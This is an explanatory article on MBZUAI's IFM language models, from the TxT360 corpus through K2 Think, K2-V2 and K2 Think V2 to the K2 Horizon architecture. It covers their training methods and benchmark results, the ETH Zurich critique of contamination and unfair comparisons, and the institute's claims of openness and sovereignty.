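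The FineWeb team, which built another web corpus, had found that models can learn less efficiently when duplicates are removed across the whole dataset. One explanation is that people copy good articles more often than bad ones, so the number of copies is some indication of quality. TxT360 therefore records how many duplicates each document had. Users can repeat widely copied documents during training, which the TxT360 team calls "rehydration", or choose a different weighting.

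TxT360 was not the best corpus for every purpose. In *Comparison with DCLM-baseline*, Hugging Face user hankcs asked about that rival dataset, and the developers reported a preliminary test with an 8-billion-parameter model. After training on about 800 billion tokens, the model scored around 36 on MMLU with DCLM-baseline but close to random guessing with TxT360. It did about equally well with either dataset on some other tests. LLM360 later added BestOfWeb, a more strictly filtered selection of the web text, and a set of synthetic questions and answers.

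A shared corpus saves other developers from repeating the cleaning. It also makes their models easier to compare, because differences between models that learn from the same text are more likely to come from their design or training. The Gaperon developers built their English data on TxT360's web text and took the weights for repeated documents from a FineWeb dataset. TxT360 was the largest part of K2-V2's training data, and IFM used a successor, TxT360-v2, for K2 Horizon.

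## How did K2 Think work, and did its claims hold up?

K2 Think, IFM's first reasoning model, was built from an existing Alibaba model and used neither K2-65B nor TxT360. The team wanted to find out how much reasoning ability it could add to a model of moderate size. In the launch announcement of 9 September 2025, MBZUAI said that the 32-billion-parameter model "outperforms flagship reasoning models that are 20X larger". The team's own measurements support a much more modest claim. Researchers at ETH Zurich made most of the case against MBZUAI's claim that month.

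### Training on long reasoning

Cheng and colleagues chose Qwen2.5-32B as their base model because Alibaba had not tuned it for reasoning, so they could test their own methods from a clean start. It was also small enough for quick experiments. They planned to apply what they learned to IFM's own models later.

SFT came first. The team used AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, a public collection of maths, code, science, instruction-following and general chat problems with long written-out reasoning. The model learned to write its reasoning before its answer, and most of the improvement came in the first third of training. The team tracked progress partly on the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), where accuracy levelled off at about 79%. On the 2025 contest, it levelled off at 72%.

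Those figures are for a single attempt per problem. When the team allowed 128 attempts at each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, the model solved 28 (93.3%) at least once. It could often reach a right answer that it missed the first time, and the later steps were all meant to make it find those answers more reliably.

The 92,000 checkable problems for RL came from Guru, a dataset that covers maths, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. A program checks each answer, for example by comparing a number or running code against tests. The training method, GRPO, compares each attempt with the model's other attempts at the same problem. An attempt with score *r* gets the value *(r − m)/s*, where *m* is the group's average score and *s* its standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are right and score 1 while the rest score 0, the average is 0.25. The right attempts get about +1.7 and the wrong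 ones about −0.6. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from the problem because every attempt has the same score.

RL helped less than the team had hoped. It improved AIME 2024 accuracy by only 5% when starting from the fine-tuned model, compared with nearly 40% when starting from Alibaba's base model, though the run from the base model still ended with much lower accuracy. Cheng and colleagues suspect that heavy fine-tuning makes a model less able to explore other ways of reasoning. A simpler cause may also have contributed. GRPO learns by comparing the scores of a group of answers to the same problem, and a model that already solves most problems produces more groups in which every answer is correct, leaving no difference to learn from.

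The team also tried to save compute during reinforcement learning (RL) by first capping answers at 16,000 tokens, then raising the cap to 32,000. The model's performance never returned to its level before RL. Several developers had reported success with this kind of schedule, so the negative result is useful. The team did not test starting the cap at the fine-tuning length and raising it from there.

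Some of the same researchers had built Guru a few months earlier. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), they concluded that RL in maths, code and science mainly draws out knowledge that a model already has from pre-training, and that RL is more likely to build new reasoning ability in subjects that pre-training covers thinly. If they are right, K2 Think's best-known results, which are in mathematics, depend a good deal on Alibaba's pre-training.

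### A plan, three answers and a judge

IFM launched the trained model as part of a larger system. When a user submits a question, an outside language model picks out the key concepts and writes a short plan, without solving the problem. K2 Think receives the question and the plan together and writes three separate answers. Another outside model compares two of them, then compares the one it judges better with the third. The user sees the answer chosen in the second comparison. Cheng and colleagues do not name the outside models or give their size.

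This kind of selection can raise a score a lot without any change to the model that writes the answers. Suppose the model solves a certain problem on 60% of attempts. Three independent attempts all fail with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, so a perfect judge would find a right answer 93.6% of the time. Picking at random would leave the score at 60%. If the judge picks a right answer over a wrong one four times out of five, the two comparisons raise the score to about 81%.

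Real gains are smaller, because some problems are so easy that every attempt succeeds and others are so hard that every attempt fails. The team measured each part on four sets of maths problems. HMMT 2025 contains 30 problems from a tournament run by Harvard and MIT students, and Omni-HARD contains the 173 hardest problems from Omni-MATH, a collection drawn from olympiads and similar contests. The last row shows Nvidia's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B, a model of the same size that is also derived from Qwen2.5-32B.

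| Accuracy, % | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | Omni-HARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Think, one attempt | 86.3 | 77.7 | 66.5 | 56.7 |
| With a plan | 85.2 | 81.0 | 71.9 | 59.0 |
| With best of three | 90.8 | 81.2 | 71.2 | 59.5 |
| With both | 90.8 | 81.2 | 73.8 | 60.7 |
| Nemotron 32B, one attempt | 87.1 | 82.7 | 67.3 | 58.9 |

Choosing among three answers produced most of the gain on AIME 2024, where the plan alone lowered the score slightly. On HMMT, the plan contributed at least as much as choosing among answers. The two together added between 3.5 and 7.3 points.

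Cheng and colleagues also credit the plan with making answers up to 12% shorter. This is less certain because they compared the bare model with the full system, so the judge may have contributed by tending to pick shorter answers. Their token counts also cover only the final response, which averaged about 30,000 tokens on Omni-HARD, compared with 35,000 for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B. But the system generates three answers and delivers only one. If the discarded answers are about as long, it generates around 90,000 tokens per problem, not counting the plan and the judging.

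### Two thousand tokens per second

Generating this much text would make the chatbot slow on ordinary hardware. IFM addressed this in two ways. One was speculative decoding, in which a quick method drafts the next few tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass, keeping those it accepts. The standard version saves time without changing the quality of the text.

The other was the Cerebras chip. To produce a token, a processor normally has to read all the model's parameters from memory, about 64 gigabytes for K2 Think at two bytes per parameter. For a single user, this reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Cerebras keeps the parameters in memory on the chip, where access is far faster. Cheng and colleagues report about 2,000 tokens per second, against roughly 200 on a typical cloud service. At those speeds, an answer of 32,000 tokens would take 16 seconds instead of 160.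 They don't specify the cloud hardware, so the tenfold speed-up is only a rough guide.

VentureBeat's *K2 Think arrives from UAE as world's fastest open source AI model* also reports that the website often responded in fractions of a second, in a test the reporter called brief and anecdotal. That speed comes from IFM's hosted service, so anyone who downloads the weights and runs them on ordinary processors won't get it.

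In the technical report's acknowledgements, the team thanks G42 for "essential computational infrastructure" and for expertise in evaluation methods and safety.

### Parity with much larger models

K2 Think's headline score was 67.99, an average over all 263 maths problems. It narrowly beat GPT-OSS 120B (67.20) and also beat the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1 (64.43). The phrase "20X larger" refers to DeepSeek V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters. Among closed models, OpenAI's o3 scored 68.68 and its GPT-5 scored 80.21.

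Comparing models by total parameters makes K2 Think look more efficient than it is. K2 Think is a dense model, so it uses all its parameters for every token, while GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek V3.1 are MoEs that use only about 5 billion and 37 billion of theirs. K2 Think needs far less memory than DeepSeek V3.1 but about as much as GPT-OSS 120B, because OpenAI released that model's weights in a compressed format. For each token, K2 Think does about six times as much arithmetic as GPT-OSS 120B and nearly as much as DeepSeek V3.1. It also writes three answers to each question, which adds to the computation.

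K2 Think's results outside mathematics were weaker. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, it scored 64.0, against 74.5 for GPT-OSS 120B and 73.2 for the smaller GPT-OSS 20B. The technical report's text describes K2 Think as "significantly outperforming" GPT-OSS 20B on this test, but the score it gives for GPT-OSS 20B, 42.2, is listed in the report's own table as a Qwen model's. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions in many subjects, K2 Think scored 10% and GPT-OSS 120B scored 19%.

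### The critique from Zurich

ETH Zurich's SRI Lab argued that IFM had overstated K2 Think's performance through contaminated tests and unfair comparisons. The lab develops MathArena, which tests language models on recent maths contests, and Cheng and colleagues took their HMMT problems from it.

The Zurich group found contamination in two tests. Using approximate text matching, it found at least 87 of the 173 Omni-HARD problems in K2 Think's training data. Both the SFT data and Guru include DeepScaleR, an older collection of maths problems that draws on Omni-MATH. About 22% of the LiveCodeBench test problems were also in the training data. The SFT data excluded programming problems published after October 2024, but IFM tested on problems going back to July.

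It is hard to say how much this raised the scores. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* found that long solutions are far harder to memorize than short ones, and that adding randomness to a model's choice of words weakens the effect of contamination. K2 Think's solutions are very long, and IFM tested it with a fairly high level of randomness, so it probably was not reciting memorized ones. However, *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) showed that training on duplicates of some test problems also improves results on other problems from the same benchmark, so removing the 87 problems from the average might not produce a clean score.

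Even a small effect would matter, however, because K2 Think leads GPT-OSS 120B by only about two problems out of 263. If training on the test problems helped it solve three that it would otherwise have missed, that would account for the whole lead. The objection stands for Omni-HARD and LiveCodeBench, but the specific overlaps do not involve AIME 2025 or HMMT.

The Zurich researchers also objected to K2 Think's use of outside models. IFM gave K2 Think a plan, three attempts and a judge, and gave every rival one attempt with no help. The researchers argued that "32 billion parameters" no longer describes such a system, since the planner and judge could be any size. This objection is the easiest to confirm because the technical report contains the numbers. With one attempt and no plan, K2 Think's average over the 263 problems falls from 68.0 to 63.6, below GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek V3.1. That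 average is also below that of Nemotron 32B, which Nvidia had released in July and which beat K2 Think on all four tests.

Building a system out of several models is legitimate, and IFM described the steps openly. But in a fair test, the rivals would have had the same planner and judge. Nemotron might well have done better than K2 Think if it had been given three attempts.

The Zurich group also complained that IFM tested some rivals at less than full strength. GPT-OSS has three levels of reasoning effort, and the group said IFM used the medium one. They thought the Qwen3 scores came from older versions, although Alibaba had released better versions in July. The technical report labels OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 as "High" but gives no level for GPT-OSS.

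OpenAI's published scores also support the objection. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, OpenAI reports 80.1% for GPT-OSS 120B, while IFM measured 77.0%. For GPT-OSS 20B, OpenAI reports 71.5% and IFM measured 65.5%. IFM's figure for o3 was also two points below OpenAI's, so some of the shortfall may come from differences in testing, but that would not explain the six-point gap for the 20B model. The objection is probably right, and it matters most for the comparison with GPT-OSS 120B because the margin there is so thin.

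The last dispute is about averaging. IFM counted every problem equally, so Omni-HARD, with 173 of the 263 problems, made up 66% of the maths score. It was also the test on which K2 Think did best relative to GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek V3.1, and the one with the known overlap. Recalculating from IFM's own scores shows how much depends on this choice:

| Average accuracy, % | Every problem equal | Every test equal | Without Omni-HARD |
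|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Think, full system | 68.0 | 76.6 | 81.9 |
| K2 Think, one attempt | 63.6 | 71.8 | 76.8 |
| Nemotron 32B | 65.8 | 74.0 | 79.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 67.2 | 78.5 | 85.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 64.4 | 77.8 | 86.0 |

Counting every problem equally is a normal method, and IFM said it did this. A larger test gives a more precise measurement. But the claim that K2 Think beats the two larger models holds only in the first column, even with the planner and judge included.

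The Zurich researchers then ran K2 Think themselves on MathArena's contests, using IFM's recommended settings. They found it competent, but well behind GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek V3.1 and slightly behind GPT-OSS 20B. IFM's own figures for K2 Think and GPT-OSS 20B are also close on the recent contests, although its average for GPT-OSS 20B was only 52.5. With one attempt each, K2 Think led by three points on AIME 2025 and trailed by three on HMMT, and GPT-OSS 20B was probably running at medium effort.

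### How IFM responded

IFM does not seem to have answered the critique directly. The version of the technical report dated 15 September 2025 describes no check for test problems in the training data and does not name the planner or judge. The model's Hugging Face page still listed the launch scores in July 2026. It labels them "pass@1", the usual term for a single attempt, and mentions neither the plan nor the choice among three answers. Someone who downloads the weights and runs the model without those steps should expect roughly 86% on AIME 2024, not the 91% on the page.

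When IFM released K2 Think V2 in January 2026, a post from MBZUAI described Guru 1.5, a revised version from which the team had removed problems that overlapped with its main tests. The post calls the 32B model "preliminary" and does not mention Zurich. Removing the overlap was the right correction for the next model, but it did not change the first model's scores.

### What "open-source" covered

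At the launch, MBZUAI spoke of "a fully transparent framework" and of reproducible, accountable AI. That is mostly fair for the work IFM did itself. The SFT data and Guru are public, and the team published code for the fine-tuning, planning and selection steps. VentureBeat reported that the model was released under the Apache 2.0 license. This openness also made the contamination charge possible, because the Zurich group could search the training data for test problems, which they could not have done with GPT-5.

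Their search could not cover the base model's pre-training data, which Alibaba has not published. The Decoder reported on experiments in which Qwen2.5 models lost accuracy on newly generated maths problems as the number of calculation steps grew, and concluded that the models rely heavily on memorized data. Alibaba launched Qwen2.5 in September 2024, too early for its training data to include AIME 2025 or the February 2025 HMMT problems, but AIME 2024 and many olympiad problems were already available.

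K2 Think was therefore not fully open by LLM360's definition. The technical report's claim that it used "only publicly available open-source datasets" is true only of post-training. The Hugging Face page calls K2 Think an "open-weights" model, which is more accurate than the press release's description.

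## What changed when the institute trained its own base model for reasoning?

On 5 December 2025, IFM released K2-V2, its replacement for the Alibaba base model used in K2 Think. IFM trained the dense, 70-billion-parameter model from scratch and began teaching it to reason long before the final fine-tuning. K2 Think V2, which added reinforcement learning, followed less than eight weeks after K2-V2, and MBZUAI called it "fully sovereign".

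Some IFM researchers had concluded from their work on Guru that RL mainly draws out abilities a model already has. If that is right, RL can do little for a base model with weak reasoning, so IFM had good reason to care about the base model.

### Twelve trillion tokens of mostly natural text

K2-V2's pre-training was fairly conventional. The model has 80 layers, like K2-65B, but uses grouped-query attention, which the earlier team had left out. Its 64 attention heads share eight sets of keys and values, which cuts the memory needed to store them to an eighth. IFM trained it on about 12 trillion tokens, almost nine times as many as for K2-65B.

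*K2-V2* reports that English web text made up 57% of the training mix, code 14% and maths only 3%. Another 16% was web documents with questions and answers from Mistral appended. Arabic text, mostly from the Jais project, made up 2%. The team designed the vocabulary for both English and Arabic.

The team also automated the response to loss spikes, which had delayed the K2-65B run by 30 days. A monitoring program restarted the job from the last good checkpoint if, over the most recent stretch of training steps, the lowest prediction error was above one threshold and the highest was above another. Brief spikes didn't meet the first condition, so training continued through them. Most spikes came in the first 40% of the run.

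### Why reasoning entered in mid-training

After pre-training, K2-V2 solved none of the AIME 2025 problems. Developers had traditionally left reasoning to fine-tuning, but IFM introduced it in mid-training, for two reasons. Ordinary text rarely spells out a long chain of reasoning, with its false starts and corrections. Other researchers had also found that RL works better on models whose mid-training included such chains.

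The team collected over 250 million different maths problems, from checking whether a large number is prime to much harder tasks. Two open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, wrote solutions with their reasoning. Nvidia's Nemotron collection supplied more solutions in maths, code and science, written by DeepSeek-R1.

A program can check the answers to maths problems, but not to most questions people ask. To cover those questions, the team wrote prompts for more than 100 styles of reasoning and applied them to real users' questions. One prompt has a model give an intuitive answer, then a deliberate one, then reconcile the two. Given the question "How do I have an epic water fight?", a Qwen model first suggested filling some water guns and running around, then produced a plan covering equipment, location, teams and safety.

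Mid-training had four stages and used 2.7 trillion tokens in all. The scores below are percentages.

| After | Context window | Tokens in stage (billions) | AIME 2025 | Knights and Knaves, 8 people | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8K | 12,250 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 74.3 |
| Mid-training 1 | 8K | 1,769 | 17.6 | 23.2 | 74.4 |
| Mid-training 2 | 64K | 590 | 25.1 | 41.3 | 73.5 |
| Mid-training 3 | 128K | 229 | 53.2 | 51.6 | 75.0 |
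| Mid-training 4 | 512K | 131 | 46.9 | 82.8 | 75.2 |

Qwen2.5-72B, a base model of similar size, scored 1.7% on AIME 2025 and 5.7% on the puzzles. It remained well ahead of K2-V2 on MMLU, at 86.1%. K2-V2's MMLU score barely changed during mid-training, so this training seems to have taught it a way of working through problems more than new facts. The developers also interpret the sudden gains at the start of some stages as changes in style or behaviour.

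Some of the jumps also depend on how the team prompted the model. On MATH, which contains competition problems, the score rose from 41% to 95% during the third stage. For each checkpoint, the team reported the better result from two prompting methods, one of which tells the model to reason at length before answering. On GSM8K, which contains school-level problems, the long-reasoning prompt scored 78% before mid-training, 61% after the first stage and 94% after the third. The model probably needed to learn the format before the prompt could help.

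MBZUAI's announcement credits the final mid-training checkpoint with 93.6% on GSM8K and 94.7% on MATH, but those scores belong to the third-stage checkpoint. The final one scored 92.5% and 91.4%. The error is small, but it hides the fact that the last stage made the model slightly worse at maths.

Contamination is an obvious worry after K2 Think. The team tested for it by giving K2-V2 part of an AIME question and checking whether it could complete the next sentence word for word. K2-V2 reproduced 14% of the sentences from 2025 and 23% of those from 2024, compared with 23% and 42% for Qwen2.5-72B. Most of the 2025 matches were the stock closing sentence that asks for a single number. This is decent evidence that K2-V2 had not simply memorized the contest, but it can't rule out that some of the 250 million practice problems were reworded versions of test problems.

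### Stretching the context window

Lengthening the context window mostly meant changing how the model represents word order. K2-V2 uses rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates pairs of numbers inside each attention head by an angle that depends on the token's position. For a token at position *p*, pair *i* turns by *p × b^(−2i/d)*, where *d* is the head size (128 here) and *b* is a constant called the base. A larger base makes most pairs turn more slowly, so distant positions in a long text remain easier to distinguish.

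The team raised the base from 500,000 to 1 million for the 64K window. It first tried the same value at 128K, but the model's performance on long texts fell. Raising the base to 10 million fixed the problem. At least 30% of the data in each stage was short text, to protect performance on ordinary questions.

On RULER, a test of finding and combining information in long texts, the model's score at 128K tokens rose from 12 after the second stage to 75 after the fourth. Qwen2.5-72B, with its own context extension, also scored 75, but Meta's much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 81. The team's RULER results stop at 128K, a quarter of the advertised 512K window, and the team acknowledges that a shortage of very long documents limits performance near the full length.

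The fourth and last stage relied on books and code because long reasoning examples were scarce, which may explain the drop on AIME. It also made the model worse at one explanation task. The third-stage checkpoint did well when asked to explain quantum entanglement to a small child, a high-school student and a graduate student, but the fourth-stage checkpoint went back and forth between magic dice, teddy bears and socks and never produced an answer.

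### One model with three levels of effort

Other developers, including Alibaba, had begun to train separate models for quick answers and for long reasoning, so anyone wanting both had to run two models. IFM trained K2-V2 to do both. In the fine-tuned version, LLM360's *K2 V2 Instruct*, the user sets the effort to low, medium or high, and the software inserts a different marker before the model's reasoning for each level.

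The model learned these levels from TxT360-3efforts, a dataset of about 10 million examples. Its questions came from public collections or from other models. GPT-OSS-120B generated most of the answers, using its own three effort levels. It also generated both sides of simulated conversations, such as one between a student working on a maths problem and a teacher who knows the solution but must not reveal it. IFM later included a subset called "3efforts-pretrain" in *SFT-Reasoning*, part of the K2 Horizon data.

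K2-V2's only post-training was a brief round of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), with three passes over 17.4 billion tokens. More reasoning effort helped most on hard problems. On AIME 2025 the model scored 27% at low effort, 62% at medium and 80% at high, while on GSM8K it scored between 92% and 95% at every level. But high effort did worse than medium on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether a model calls other software correctly, scoring 48% compared with 52%. The developers suspect this is partly because most of their tool-use examples contained no written reasoning.

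MBZUAI said that K2-V2 outperformed Qwen2.5-72B and approached the much larger Qwen3-235B. These are IFM's own measurements from December 2025, with the reasoning versions of both Qwen3 models and with K2-V2 and GPT-OSS at high effort:

| Accuracy, % | K2-V2 | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-235B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 80.2 | 15.2 | 74.2 | 88.8 | 87.9 |
| HMMT 2025 | 71.4 | 9.8 | 63.8 | 84.2 | 88.3 |
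| GPQA Diamond | 69.3 | 50.5 | 67.8 | 80.7 | 77.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 77.0 | 71.6 | 72.4 | 81.0 | 76.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 67.0 | 36.7 | 75.8 | 72.8 | 80.9 |
| LongBench v2 | 42.6 | 47.2 | 52.0 | 60.9 | 49.2 |

K2-V2 beat Qwen2.5-72B on every test here except LongBench, which asks questions about long documents. But Qwen2.5-72B was more than a year old and Alibaba had not trained it for long reasoning, so the huge margins in maths mean little. "Approaches" overstates how close K2-V2 came to Qwen3-235B, which led by 9 to 13 points on the first three tests.

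Qwen3-32B is a more revealing comparison because it generated much of K2-V2's reasoning data and is less than half K2-V2's size. K2-V2 did better in maths and slightly better in science, but clearly worse in programming and on long documents. According to the technical report's table, DeepSeek-V3.1 was the only reasoning model K2-V2 beat on LongBench, but the report's text says K2-V2 beat all of them except GPT-OSS.

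The claim that K2-V2 is the strongest fully open model is better supported. Its main rival was Olmo 3.1 32B Think from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit. Although only Olmo had been trained with RL, K2-V2 scored 6 points higher on AIME 2025, 17 higher on HMMT and 9 higher on GPQA Diamond. Olmo was better at short programming tasks.

### K2 Think V2

IFM left out RL partly to show what the base model could do with simple fine-tuning. The team also measured how often K2-V2 solved a problem at least once in several attempts. That rate kept rising with more attempts, so the model could reach correct answers that it usually missed, and RL could reward those answers.

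The team again used GRPO for K2 Think V2, but MBZUAI describes several changes to the standard method. The team removed a penalty for moving away from the starting model and a separate term that controls how much the model's word choice varies. It also set the randomness of the attempts as high as it could without making the text incoherent, because varied attempts give GRPO more to compare.

IFM also made only one update per batch of attempts, so every attempt came from the current version of the model. Developers often make several updates per batch, but the later updates then use text that a slightly older version wrote. To limit the problems this causes, they cap how far a token's probability can move in one batch. IFM raised the upper cap to 1.28 times the old probability, but with only one update per batch, the cap should rarely matter.

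Training lasted only about 200 steps with answers capped at 32,000 tokens, then 50 steps with a cap of 64,000. An early cap on answer length did lasting damage to the first K2 Think, but there is no sign of similar damage here, perhaps because 98% of K2-V2's fine-tuning examples were under 8,000 tokens, well below even the lower cap.

The problems came mainly from Guru 1.5. The team had removed any that overlapped with the tests, filtered the problems by how difficult they were for K2-V2, and added science questions from Nvidia's Nemotron data.

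MBZUAI's page for K2 Think V2 lists scores of 90.4% on AIME 2025, 84.8% on HMMT and 73.0% on GPQA Diamond, averaged over 16 runs. Those are higher than K2-V2's scores by 10 points on AIME, 13 on HMMT and 4 on GPQA Diamond. This fits the idea that RL makes a model more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve, and helps much less with problems that require knowledge the model lacks. On Humanity's Last Exam, K2 Think V2 scored 9.5%, no better than the first K2 Think's 10%.

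These scores are also easier to interpret than the first model's, because the page labels them as single attempts and neither the page nor MBZUAI's post mentions an outside planner or judge. But the first model's page used the same label incorrectly, so an independent run would be reassuring.

### What outside testers found

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models and publishes rankings, evaluated K2 Think V2 for the January launch. MBZUAI reported that RL raised the model's overall score by four points. Accuracy on questions about long documents rose from 33% to 53%, and the hallucination rate fell from 89% to 52%.

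That rate comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge on which a model can decline to answer. It is the share of questions the model answers wrongly, out of all those it doesn't get right. Out of 100 such questions, K2-V2 would answer 89 wrongly and more or less decline to answer the other 11. K2 Think V2 would answer 52 wrongly. This is a big improvement, and slightly surprising for a model trained mainly on maths, code and science.

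It is still a high rate compared with the best models on Artificial Analysis's list, which had rates between 17% and 25% in the spring of 2026. MBZUAI suggested using K2 Think V2 for investment decisions, because an investor needs a model that doesn't make up financial figures. A model that invents an answer in half the cases where it lacks one is a poor fit for that job unless someone checks its answers.

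By October 2026, Artificial Analysis gave K2 Think V2 an estimated 11 points on its main index, against a median of 8 for open-weight models with 40 to 150 billion parameters. K2-V2 scored an estimated 10, according to Artificial Analysis' *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do K2-V2 (High)*. Neither figure can be compared with January's because the index had changed. Its nine tests now focused more on office work, software engineering and other jobs that require tools, and MBZUAI had said at the launch that K2 Think V2 was not yet tuned for such jobs.

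Both models did better on openness. They score 89 out of 100 on the company's Openness Index, tied for first with Olmo 3 and the Swiss model Apertus. They lose points only because the licences for their training data require attribution.

### Whose model is it?

In its launch announcement, MBZUAI tied K2 Think V2 to "the UAE's technological sovereignty" and promised a "Truly Independent Data Pipeline". IFM called the model "100% sovereign" in a post and said that the team had used "only IFM-curated data". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *MBZUAI Unveils K2 Think V2* also presented the launch as a step towards sovereign AI infrastructure for the UAE.

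"Curated" is accurate. IFM chose the data, filtered it and published it. But people could easily take "independent" to mean that IFM or the public also wrote it, and a large part of the reasoning data came from other laboratories' models:

| Stage | Synthetic text | Teacher models |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Questions and answers on web documents | Mistral-7B |
| Mid-training | Solutions to maths problems | Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-120B |
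| Mid-training | Further maths, code and science solutions | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Mid-training | Styles of reasoning and planning | Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-32B |
| SFT | Most answers, and simulated conversations | GPT-OSS-120B |

The training data included answers by OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B at two stages. According to the K2-V2 report, GPT-OSS sometimes wrote phrases like "Now to answer as ChatGPT" in its reasoning, and the team had to search for these and filter them out. The team then trained K2-V2 on separate examples, also written by GPT-OSS, so that the model would identify itself as K2.

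MBZUAI can still make a reasonable case for independence. IFM wrote the software for mid-training and trained all of K2-V2's parameters itself, whereas the first K2 Think inherited parameters from Alibaba. The teachers are open-weight models, so their developers cannot cut off a laboratory that has already downloaded them. The team also removed maths questions written by commercial models, to make sure it was allowed to train on the data. IFM published the teachers' answers, so others can search them for errors or replace them.

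RL also let the model learn from its own attempts rather than only imitate its teacher, GPT-OSS-120B. K2 Think V2 scored higher on AIME 2025 than the 87.9% that IFM had measured for GPT-OSS-120B, but it scored lower than its teacher on HMMT and GPQA Diamond.

The main objection is that K2-V2's reasoning came from teacher models. K2-V2 scored zero on AIME 2025 until IFM trained it on the teachers' solutions. IFM could not easily have raised that score with RL alone, because under GRPO a model learns nothing from a problem it fails every time. IFM would have had to start with easier problems and work up, and nobody has measured how much training that would take. The teachers' own training data is also mostly secret, so outsiders can read the text GPT-OSS wrote for K2-V2 but can't trace its mistakes or biases to their source.

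Qwen and DeepSeek models generated much of K2-V2's reasoning data, which is in tension with MBZUAI's argument for K2-V2. The university's December article *K2-V2* warned that developers cannot audit or fully trust Chinese open-weight models, including Qwen and DeepSeek, because they don't know what went into them. It offered K2-V2 as the fully open alternative.

The Openness Index's published method accounts for a third-party base model, which may limit a model's score, but it has no category for third-party teacher models.

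"Sovereign" is therefore a fair description if it means that IFM holds the weights, data and code and can keep using them without another AI laboratory's permission, but misleading if it means that IFM developed the model's reasoning ability on its own. Even the narrower meaning doesn't cover the hardware, since IFM trained K2-V2 on Nvidia H200 processors.

With the published data and checkpoints, a laboratory with enough computing power could measure how much the teacher models contributed to the AIME score. It could start from the K2-V2 checkpoint before mid-training, replace the teachers' solutions with ones that K2-V2 wrote and a program checked, and compare the resulting score with the original.

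## What is new in the design of the K2 Horizon models?

K2-V2 and K2 Think V2 were conventional dense models, and most of IFM's new ideas were in how it trained them. For K2 Horizon, IFM also changed the design, though much of the architecture still comes from other laboratories. According to *K2-Horizon*, the 3.7B, 7B and 32B models have the same depth, width and arrangement of attention heads as Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. The expert layers of the two sparse models follow a design from DeepSeek. IFM used these layouts without reusing the other laboratories' parameters.

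IFM's own additions are Mixture-of-Value Attention (MoVA), a new attention gate, a normalization step called Grouped RMSNorm, and Uno, an add-on that makes a trained model generate text faster. Only the 36B-A4B has MoVA and the gate. The 3.7B, 7B, 32B and 36B-A4B all have Grouped RMSNorm. The flagship doesn't have MoVA, the gate or Grouped RMSNorm, so its scores are not evidence for or against them.

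### The six models

| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active per token (billions) | Layers | Experts per layer | Context (tokens) | Weights (GiB) | Intended devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 1.1 | 0.9 | 28 | None | 128K | 2.0 | Watches, glasses, phones |
| 3.7B | 5.1 | 3.8 | 36 | None | 512K | 9.4 | Phones, personal computers |
| 7B | 9.0 | 6.9 | 36 | None | 512K | 16.8 | Phones, personal computers |
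| 32B | 34.8 | 32.2 | 64 | None | 512K | 64.8 | Laptops, on-premise servers |
| 36B-A4B | 37.4 | 4.7 | 48 | 100, of which 8 active | 512K | 69.7 | On-premise servers |
| 375B-A23B | 379.2 | 23.6 | 61 | 192, of which 8 active | 512K | 706.3 | Servers with several processors |

Both sparse models also run one shared expert for every token, and their first three layers have no experts. A GiB is about 7% larger than a gigabyte.

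MBZUAI's announcement presented the 0.9B as small enough for a watch and the 7B as small enough for a phone. But the K2 Team's technical report describes the 0.9B as a model for phones and the 3.7B and 7B as models for consumer hardware in general. At two bytes per parameter, the 7B needs about 17 GiB for its weights alone, so it would have to be compressed to run on a phone.

The active parameter counts in the table and in the model names leave out the vocabulary. *K2-Horizon-36B* and *K2-Horizon-375B*, from the developers of vLLM, a program for running models on servers, include it and list 5.95 billion active parameters for the "A4B" model and 26.67 billion for the "A23B". The most realistic figures are in between, at about 5.3 and 25.1 billion, because a model looks up only one row of its input vocabulary to process a token but uses its whole output vocabulary. According to the K2 Team,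 the two models read 9.9 and 46.8 GiB of weights for each token, which matches these figures.

### Attention and its cache

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. The feed-forward part processes every token separately, and attention brings in information from earlier tokens. A vector, or list of numbers, represents each token. Attention multiplies this vector by three matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the similarity scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to take a weighted average of those tokens' values.

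In "Maria lost her keys, so she called a locksmith", the query for "she" might match the key for "Maria" best. The value for "Maria" would then supply most of the information that attention adds to "she".

The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the text grows, so the software stores them in a KV cache. In the 36B-A4B, each layer stores 1,024 numbers for a token's key and 1,024 for its value. At two bytes per number, each token takes up 4 KiB per layer, or 192 KiB across all 48 layers.

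### MoVA: experts inside attention

Most MoE models, including the K2 Horizon flagship, have experts only in the feed-forward part. MoVA also applies expert routing to the values. An ordinary attention layer of the same width would have one value matrix, with 2,560 × 1,024 weights, which turns a token's 2,560 numbers into a value of 1,024 numbers. A MoVA layer has 64 such matrices. For each token, a router picks four of them, and the layer computes

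*V(x) = Σ pᵢ · SiLU(x Wᵢ)*

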